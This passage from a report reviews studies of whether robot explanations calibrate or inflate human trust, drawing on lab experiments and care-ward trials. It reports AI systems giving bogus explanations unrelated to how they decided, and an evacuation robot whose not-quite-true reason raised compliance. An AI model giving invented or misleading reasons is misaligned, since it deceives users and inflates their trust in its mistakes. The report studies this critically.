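The wording is limited to the information the robot has. "The lift is broken" would be a guess, since someone may have propped its door open. "You have missed your tablets" might also be false, because a nurse could have brought a dose without telling the robot. For the same reason, the robot should not advise her to take spare tablets from a cupboard, and the nurse can check the medication record first.

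Other answers would serve her less well. "I could not complete the delivery because I was not able to reach your room" is true, but she might get up to look for something blocking her door. "I'm sorry, it won't happen again" is a promise the robot cannot keep while the lift is out of action. A brief "I'm sorry" before the full answer would do no harm. The robot also should not try to solve the problem by asking a visitor to carry the tablets upstairs, since people in Lee and colleagues' safety story wanted it to avoid this kind of risk.

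The robot should also have alerted the nurse as soon as the third call failed, because the resident might have been asleep or unaware of the time. If the lift fails again the next evening, the resident already knows the cause and is more likely to be annoyed than puzzled. The robot can then start with what is being done: "The nurse is bringing your tablets at ten past eight. The lift still isn't coming." It should say that the nurse is coming only if the nurse has confirmed it.

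## Experiments on whether explanations make people trust a robot too much

An explanation that restores a user's trust doesn't help the user if the robot isn't trustworthy. To test whether explanations calibrate trust, as Winfield and colleagues expect, or only raise it, researchers must compare how often users accept the robot's actions when it is right and when it is wrong. Explanations improve calibration if they widen the gap between those two rates.

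### Which mistakes get through

Suppose a robot carries out 100 tasks and gets 80 right. Its user accepts or rejects each result, and she decides correctly when she accepts a right result or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted, out of 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong actions accepted, out of 20 | 15 (75%) | 18 (90%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |
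| All actions accepted | 85 | 96 |
| Correct decisions by the user | 75 | 80 |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that explanations raised acceptance from 85 to 96 and correct decisions from 75 to 80. But people also accept three more of the robot's mistakes, and the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect suggestions has shrunk.

The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong actions is a crude measure, because it necessarily shrinks when someone accepts nearly everything. Comparing odds, however, gives a different picture. Without explanations, the odds of accepting an action are 2.3 times as high when it is right as when it is wrong, and with explanations they are 4.3 times as high. Researchers should therefore publish both acceptance rates instead of a single score, so that a care home can work out the consequences of the extra mistakes.

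Here, with explanations, users reject eight fewer right actions but accept three more mistakes. If accepting a mistake does *h* times as much harm as rejecting a right action, explanations leave the user worse off when *h* is above about 2.7 (8 ÷ 3). For a robot that fetches clothes, *h* may be close to 1, because putting up with the wrong jumper is about as annoying as sending back the right one. For a robot that fetches tablets, *h* is far higher, because rejecting the right box means a call to the nurse and a short wait, while accepting the wrong one could put the resident in hospital.

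The trade is also hard to defend when one person saves the time and another bears the risk. A night carer who accepts all the robot's reports will finish her round sooner, but a resident the robot has reported as asleep may be lying on the floor. A care home also shouldn't accept the trade when nobody would notice a mistake in time to correct it.

Trust scores cannot show this kind of trade-off. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of AI systems in general, 60 of which measured trust mainly by questionnaire. They found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.20² = 0.04). They call the correlation moderate in their summary but weak in their main text, and it is weak by the convention they cite. Judging by the spread they report,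 the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. Their analysis does not separate deserved from undeserved trust, so even a strong correlation would not have shown whether explanations made people better judges of the systems or merely more trusting.

### A faulty robot that says how sure it is

The best evidence that explanations can improve how well people calibrate their trust comes from a study of a simulated robot. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, analysed data from 140 people who took part online, searching the buildings of a simulated foreign town. The robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but anyone who met danger without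 it had to restart the mission.

The robot was always right for about half the participants. For the rest, it had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, and about one in six of its verdicts was wrong. Some robots gave only a verdict. Others added how confident they were, for example "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or reported what each sensor had detected. The results below are for the faulty robot.

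| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust, out of 7 | Correct decisions | Right verdicts followed (estimate) | Wrong verdicts followed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 71.9% | 78% | 57% |
| Its confidence | 6.15 | 91.9% | 96% | 28% |
| Its sensor readings | 6.07 | 87.0% | 91% | 34% |

The last two columns are calculated from overall figures that Wang and colleagues published. Someone who follows a wrong verdict adds to the share of verdicts followed but not to the share of correct decisions, and someone who ignores a wrong verdict does the reverse. Therefore

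share of verdicts followed − share of correct decisions = error rate × (2 × share of wrong verdicts followed − 1)

Without explanations, people followed 74.2 per cent of verdicts and made the correct decision 71.9 per cent of the time. If one in six verdicts was wrong, they followed about 57 per cent of the wrong ones. The estimates are rough, because people who restarted missions may have seen a different share of wrong verdicts. But whatever the exact share, the figures imply that people followed more than half of the wrong verdicts without explanations and fewer than half with them.

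Explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the faulty robot overall, but they did change which verdicts people followed. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 21 percentage points to 68 with confidence statements and 58 with sensor readings. With the perfect robot, explanations did not significantly affect anything Wang and colleagues measured.

Going by the questionnaire alone, people would have seemed to trust the faulty robot too much. They rated it at 6.15 when it stated its confidence, almost as high as the 6.39 that others gave the perfect robot without explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful. This is plausible, since a colleague who makes mistakes but warns you when she is unsure is easier to work with than one who gives no warning.

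The confidence figures helped because they tended to fall when the robot was wrong. When its broken camera missed a gunman, readings from its other sensors, which still worked, could conflict with the camera's and lower the robot's confidence. Users would get no such warning from a robot whose confidence stayed high during its mistakes. People who heard only a confidence figure also felt that they understood how the robot made its decisions, although the figure did not explain this and they could not have used it to identify the broken camera.

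### Following a robot out of a fire

People may rely on a robot they have seen fail even if it explains nothing. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports an experiment with a physical robot, fire alarms and artificial smoke. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher was steering, to a meeting room. For some volunteers it went into the wrong room and circled twice, and for others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. When smoke then filled the hallway, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

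Georgia Tech reports that all the volunteers followed the robot in the emergency, however badly it had guided them before. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 followed it, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. The lower count probably includes trials in which the robot also made obvious mistakes during the emergency, which was the only thing that made people question it. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

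The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations other than excessive trust that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. Following the robot is therefore weak evidence of believing it. The result is still relevant to care, because a care home resident might also do as a robot tells her out of politeness.

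The robot in the smoke experiment gave no explanations. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of adding them in a simulated evacuation. The robot first led online participants to a meeting room by a roundabout route, in a figure of eight around some office cubicles. When the alarm went off, the robot pointed in the opposite direction to a running crowd. About 60 people saw each of the robot's messages.

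| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages raised the share significantly compared with no message, and the people who saw no message had taken part in a separate, earlier study. The last message was also significantly more persuasive than the bare invitation, though it wasn't strictly true, because the two exits were equally far away. A longer message, in which the robot described its camera and its knowledge of the building, persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the escape.

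This experiment shows that a relevant reason can make people comply with a robot they have cause to doubt. Both exits were safe and each person decided only once, so the experiment does not show that the reason made their decisions worse. To measure whether people's trust matched the robot's reliability, Nayyar and colleagues would have had to make the robot right for some people and wrong for others.

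### Reasons with nothing in them

"Because I am a robot" is an empty explanation, one that has the form of a reason but adds no information. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and others at a library photocopier, which Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. When a researcher asked to go first with five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed. Agreement rose to 94 per cent when the researcher added "because I'm in a rush". It was almost as high, at 93 per cent, with "because I have to make copies", which added no information because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies.

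Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up phone app for dieting. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and a third saw real ones that included how certain the system was. Trust ratings were similar for empty and real explanations, and mostly higher than for none. Four of the ten people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

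With groups this small, a difference of four to none has a p-value of about 0.09, so it could be due to chance. The empty explanations also had some content. One told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the four people who chose the salad after reading the empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother. This promise may have persuaded them, rather than the word "since". Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, because the mother would eat it if the alternatives made too much difference.

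Another screen-based experiment had the opposite result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how it reached its answers, than when it gave none. Most participants tended to rely on their own intuition. People have opinions about songs, and a stated reason may have given them something to disagree with. A resident has fewer opinions about how a robot reads a medicine label, so she may be easier to persuade.

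An explanation that looks odd can also make people trust a good system too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used a program that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to them, they significantly underestimated its accuracy, even though they had seen its results. This is a problem for robots that learn, because a faithful account of what a neural network responded to may seem stranger than an invented reason.

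### Making the user think first

A user can benefit from a faithful explanation only if she considers what it says. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people do this, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

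In two versions, the advice and its explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. In the three forcing versions, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to see it.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
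| Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

By these averages, people accepted right advice about 72 per cent of the time when they saw it at once and 67 per cent of the time in the forcing versions. Forcing widened the gap between accepting right and wrong advice from roughly 8 points to 19. But it did not end over-trust, since people who had no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

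Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice about ingredients, but not significantly more likely to follow its correct advice.

The version with a button is the closest to an explanation button, but its button revealed the advice as well as the reasons, so people had to think about the question before they pressed it. By contrast, a robot has usually put the tablets on the table before anyone asks why. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show that the button alone reduced over-trust. It also cannot show whether explanations caused the over-trust, because nobody saw advice without an explanation.

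People found the forcing versions more complex, and these versions helped mainly those who enjoy thinking hard. In that half of the participants, the share of wrong advice followed fell from 77 to 57 per cent. In the other half it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse. A resident who is tired or in pain could find even one extra question too much.

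The results from screens carry over to robots only in part. Failing to examine reasons is a habit of the listener, so people probably do it with a robot's spoken answers too, but how much they would rely on the robot is much less certain. In the simulated evacuation, 12 per cent of people followed a robot that had misled them, while nearly everyone followed the physical one, although the simulation also had a crowd running the other way. A person can reject advice on a screen with one click, but to reject what a robot has done, a resident may have to get up, find her glasses or call someone. She might therefore accept more of its mistakes than the people in these experiments did, even if she has the same doubts.

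### What a robot should disclose

In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) argue that a robot should give people the information they need to judge it, rather than reasons to trust it more. They take three kinds of information from Lee and See's earlier work on automation.

| Kind of information | What the user learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the designers built the robot to do | "I carry medicine boxes. I can't check the tablets inside them." |
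| Process | How it does the task | "I choose the box by its colour and its place on the shelf." |
| Performance | How well it does the task | "I bring the right box 90 per cent of the time." |

A robot's answer to "why did you do that?" usually explains only how it made its choice. "I chose this box because it is blue" may accurately describe the robot's reason, but a resident can't tell from it how often the robot confuses two blue boxes, which she needs to know to decide whether to read the label.

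Performance figures should also be specific to the task. Suppose a robot carries 95 plates without a mistake and delivers five boxes of tablets, one of which is wrong. It has done 99 per cent of its jobs correctly but only 80 per cent of its medicine deliveries, and a resident who heard the first figure would have good reason to take the tablets without checking them. Sanneman and Shah still consider an overall figure useful as a starting point when the robot does something new. They also want robots to disclose how reliable their explanations are.

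Statements of confidence have had mixed results. Confidence figures helped people working with the simulated scout, but in the diet experiment by Buçinca and colleagues they made no significant difference to how people handled wrong advice. This may be because people who doubted the scout had the easy and safe option of putting on the gear, while people who doubted the diet advice had to find a better answer among about ten ingredients. If this is right, a robot that admits doubt should also offer a simple check, as in "I'm not sure this is your box. Please read me the name on the label."

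The program behind the scout could also report a known error rate, such as how often its camera would miss a gunman, but Wang and colleagues left this out of their experiment. A care home would need someone to count the robot's mistakes to get such a figure, including those that residents never noticed. The way the figure is worded may matter too. Wang and colleagues cite a study of medical choices in which participants decided better when they saw a risk as a percentage than as "2 out of 3", though the participants said they preferred words to numbers.

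Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the stricter forms of cognitive forcing for the few decisions where they are likely to help most. A care robot could hand over a jumper without comment but keep its medicine drawer locked until the resident or a carer has read out the name on the box. Sanneman and Shah recommend measuring trust with both a questionnaire and a record of what people do. A care home could collect that record by occasionally putting a harmless dummy box with the wrong name in the medicine drawer, under a nurse's supervision, and counting how often anyone objects.

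## What has been observed in care facilities and homes

Nursing staff at El Carme, a care centre in Badalona, Spain, had a working explanation button for seven weeks. Their ward mainly treats frail older people with orthopaedic conditions. A TIAGo robot patrolled the rooms and sent an alarm to the staff's phones when it got stuck or detected a person on the floor, a high-risk patient out of bed or a closed door. After dealing with an alarm, a nurse could press the button in the app to read two questions and answers about why the robot had raised the alarm or how to fix the problem.

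### How often people asked

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) reports that the 31 nurses and nursing assistants used the button to ask for an explanation after 12 per cent of alarms about the robot's own failures, but after only 1 per cent of alarms about something it had detected.

Many of the robot's detection alarms were false, so participants had plenty to ask about. But a nurse who has just seen on her phone that the "fallen" patient is sitting in a chair can dismiss the alarm without knowing what caused the camera to detect a fall. One participant said of these alarms that an explanation was fine, "but if not, I'm not interested either". An explanation is more useful when the robot is stuck, because the nurse has to do something about it.

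Children seem to have been no keener. Kaptein followed 48 children with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 14, who used a health app in the Netherlands and Italy for two and a half to three months. The children met a small humanoid robot at the hospital and took home a tablet with an animated version of it. When this character asked a quiz question or gave a tip, it automatically explained why about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, the app usually showed a question mark that the child could press to see the reason.

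The explanations came in two styles, and only three children requested both. Others may have requested one, but Kaptein gives no total and says only that the children did not press the question mark often. The explanations they got without asking may have been enough for them. The answers were also fairly uninformative, because an activity could serve many learning goals and the program picked one at random as the reason. A child who wondered "why this question now?" might not have found out.

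### What nurses wanted to know

Before the trial at El Carme, the researchers worked with the staff to find out what they needed to understand. In *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024) describe how engineers steered a prototype round the ward by remote control for four hours a day over seven days, covering all the shifts. They then listed 37 situations that might confuse the nursing staff. They scored each from 0 to 5 for how often it was likely to happen and for how badly it would confuse people, then averaged the two scores to decide which situations to test first.

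A false alarm about a fall scored 3 both for how common it was and for how baffling it was. A rare but baffling event that scored 1 and 5 would also average 3, so averaging can understate unusual problems. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that some projects should use the higher of the two scores instead.

For the false alarm, they planned to show the robot's picture straight away, with the reason for the alarm and a colour showing how confident the robot was. They expected that nurses would then not need to ask for further explanation. The 1 per cent figure from the later trial suggests they were right.

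The staff agreed that the picture helped them decide whether to act. They also wanted phone notifications to include the location and to use a different sound for each kind of alarm, so they would know what had happened without unlocking the phone. Most of this information is about what happened and where, and staff need to receive it without asking.

Managers were more interested in explanations after the event, which would help them trace incidents, while nursing staff cared more about how well the robot performed. A detailed record suits the managers' purpose better than an explanation button. *More transparency needed in human-robot interactions in nursing care, researchers say* (Medical Xpress, 2024) describes a recorder for GARMI, a German care robot. The recorder logs every interaction and reconstructs it in a virtual, anonymised form so that people can work out what went wrong in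 an accident.

At El Carme, the robot sent pictures to authorised phones only during an alarm, and the system never stored them. This protected patients' privacy, but a manager who wanted to know the next morning why the robot had mistaken a chair for a fall would have had no picture to look at.

The prototype also showed that people can be wrong about what will help them. Staff had expected a delivery robot to be useful, but when they tried it, most patients could not reach the items, and entering a destination and waiting for the robot took longer than carrying the items by hand. An explanation button could also seem useful beforehand and disappoint in practice, because three or four people look after the ward at night and reading an answer takes time from their other work.

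### What changes over weeks

Laboratory studies provide little evidence about this because few last long enough. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a review by Baxter and others in which only 5 of 96 studies of people and robots included more than one interaction per person.

At El Carme, staff regularly rated their own understanding of the robot and took a six-question test on how it worked. Both scores were significantly higher in week ten than before training. The two scores did not differ significantly at the start, but by week ten staff rated their understanding higher than their test results justified (p = 0.01). Everyone had access to an explanation button, so it is unclear whether the button increased or reduced this overconfidence.

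Some of that confidence may have extended to the robot's abilities. Three patients fell during the trial, and the robot detected none of the falls because it was idle or in other rooms. Yet the researchers thought its presence had a kind of placebo effect on staff and patients. Although the robot patrolled one room at a time, for an average of 6.7 hours a day, one enthusiastic user said, "We cannot be there all night, but the robot can." The button could not correct this impression because it appeared only after an alarm, and a missed fall produces no alarm.

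Use of the robot also rose and fell with events on the ward. Around the fourth week, patients and staff arrived from a palliative unit, and both reported use and average understanding fell. The newcomers had less experience of the robot and were more sceptical about it. Care homes regularly get new staff and residents, so some people will always be new to the robot. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) uses a similar hospital patrol robot as an example, and fitting explanations to the individual would make sense on a ward like this.

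People can also learn how a robot behaves without being given an explanation. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot for three weeks. One woman learned to wait when the robot stopped until it moved again. The participants also changed how they used its descriptions of their surroundings as they became familiar with the robot. If people press an explanation button less after a month, they may have learned what they needed or given up on the answers.

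Boredom is another possible reason. *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital* (Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that spent 15 days in a Viennese hospital for people with dementia or several serious illnesses. It patrolled the ground-floor corridors and, twice a day, invited passers-by to read about the project on its screen. People kept coming up to it, but left when they found the same content as before. "It always tells the same!" one of them complained. A robot with only a few stock explanations could get a similar response.

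### Whether explanations changed what people did

Of these field studies, only the one with children with diabetes compared giving an explanation with giving none, and the result was not what Kaptein expected. Whenever a child opened the app, the character showed four activities and recommended the first. Depending on the experimental condition, it gave no reason, stated a goal, or stated the goal as a feeling.

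| What the character added | Example | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Let's do the first activity." | 23% |
| A goal | "I want you to learn how to recognise high blood sugar." | 7% |
| A goal put as a feeling | "It would make me happy if you learned how to recognise high blood sugar." | 11% |

The overall difference was significant (p = 0.037), but no pairwise difference between conditions remained significant after correction. When Kaptein combined the two kinds of explanation in an additional test, children followed 9 per cent of the explained recommendations and 23 per cent of the unexplained ones (p = 0.011). Only 15 children had enough data for these comparisons. Explanations did not significantly affect how long the children played the quiz or how often they asked for another tip.

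Kaptein offers three possible reasons. The children may not have read the longer messages and picked an activity more or less at random, they may have decided that they already knew what the activity would teach them, or the explanation may have made them stubborn. The first reason fits the results poorly. A child who picked at random from four activities would follow the recommendation about 25 per cent of the time, which is close to the figure without an explanation and well above the figure with one. If the second reason is right, the explanations worked by helping children skip lessons they did not need, although a company that measured success by how many recommendations users follow would count this as a failure.

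In Vienna, the robot sometimes got lost and called for help, and its screen showed instructions for pushing it back to the middle of the corridor. Six of the ten employees whom Hebesberger and colleagues interviewed had seen this happen. Two helped the robot and four fetched someone else. Those who did not help said they didn't know what to do or were afraid of damaging it. In the laboratory, people who heard a clear instruction usually followed it, but they knew they were there to work with the robot. Staff who walk past a 75-kilogram machine may also need to be told that they can push it without breaking anything.

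### Residents and people with dementia

In Vienna, 25 of the 45 employees who answered the question did not consider the robot's behaviour predictable. Some were unsure whether it had noticed them and would move out of the way, and its sudden appearances seemed to frighten people. An explanation button is little use to someone who meets a robot coming round a corner. Hebesberger and colleagues recommend cues that show what the robot will do next, such as flashing lights or a head that turns in the direction of travel.

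The residents had more basic difficulties. Older people leaned forward and squinted at the small print on the screen, and held their heads close to the robot to hear its faint voice. Many people tried to talk to the robot, which had no speech recognition, and became frustrated when it did not reply. The employees mostly found the volume appropriate, so a designer who had asked only them would have missed the residents' difficulty hearing it.

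Hebesberger and colleagues watched the residents but did not interview them or give them questionnaires, because many could not have understood complex questions or answered them reliably. So we know that some had trouble hearing the robot, but not what they thought of it. At El Carme, the researchers designed the explanations with and for the staff. Neither study shows whether a person with dementia would remember to use an explanation button, follow the answer or feel calmer afterwards. Researchers could learn something by watching whether a resident who hears "I'm going to charge" still gets up to follow the robot.

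Some evidence suggests that older people in general want explanations from technology at home. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a paper on conversational assistants such as smart speakers, cites a study by Gleaton in which older adults frequently questioned AI systems and expected usable explanations if they were to keep using them. An assistant that reminds someone to take a tablet raises some of the same questions as a robot that brings it, but the assistant cannot startle people by moving around or carry off their belongings.

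In *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) interviewed older people about the tasks they would give a robot. The participants preferred physical help to company or care, and wanted to stay in control. This supports the argument that users should be able to question and overrule their robots, though people who want control may not also want to hear a robot's reasons.

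### Robots on sale

None of these studies tested an explanation function on the robot vacuums, companion robots or home humanoids on sale in 2026. The manuals for those products, and preferably the robots themselves, still need to be checked for one. Several common features could be mistaken for the "why" function at level 3 of the IEEE draft standard. The examples here are invented.

| Feature | Example | Is it a "why" function? |
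|---|---|---|
| Error message | "Wheel blocked. Clean the wheel." | Only in part: it explains why the robot stopped, but covers only faults |
| Activity history | "Kitchen cleaned, 10.14 to 10.31." | No: it records what the robot did |
| Map | The bedroom is grey because the robot did not clean it. | No: it doesn't say why the robot missed the room |
| Spoken conversation | "I skipped the bedroom because the door was shut." | Yes, if the answer comes from what the robot recorded |

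Conversation is the hardest ability to judge, because a robot that can chat cannot necessarily explain what it has just done. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* describes Lio, a commercial care robot that facilities in Germany and Switzerland have tried, some for more than a year. Lio can remind people to take their medication and hold simple conversations.

A buyer can test whether a robot's explanations come from its log. She shuts the bedroom door, lets the robot miss the room and asks why it did. Then she asks about something that never happened, such as "Why did you stop in the hall?" A robot that uses its log should reply that it has no record of stopping there, while one that makes up explanations will probably give a reason anyway.

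The app at El Carme came close to level 3 for alarms, but it offered only two questions at a time and did not cover the robot's other behaviour. The children's question mark explained quiz questions and tips, but because the goal was chosen at random, it is doubtful that the answer gave the real reason.

### The missing count

Care homes most need to know how often people press the button once the robot is no longer new. The percentages from El Carme are averages for the whole trial, so they cannot show whether use fell. They may also be too high, because the researchers thought that regular observation had affected how the staff behaved.

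It would take a long trial to find out. Suppose a ward has 5 failure alarms and 100 detection alarms a week. At El Carme's rates, the staff would press the button

5 × 0.12 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.6 times a week

between them. If use then halved after a month, researchers would expect about six presses in the first four weeks and three in the next four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need several wards or many months, and would have to record how often the robot failed or did something odd, since fewer presses might only mean that the robot had improved. They would also have to give the button to residents. At El Carme it was on the staff's phones, so the trial provides no estimate of how often a patient would have used it.
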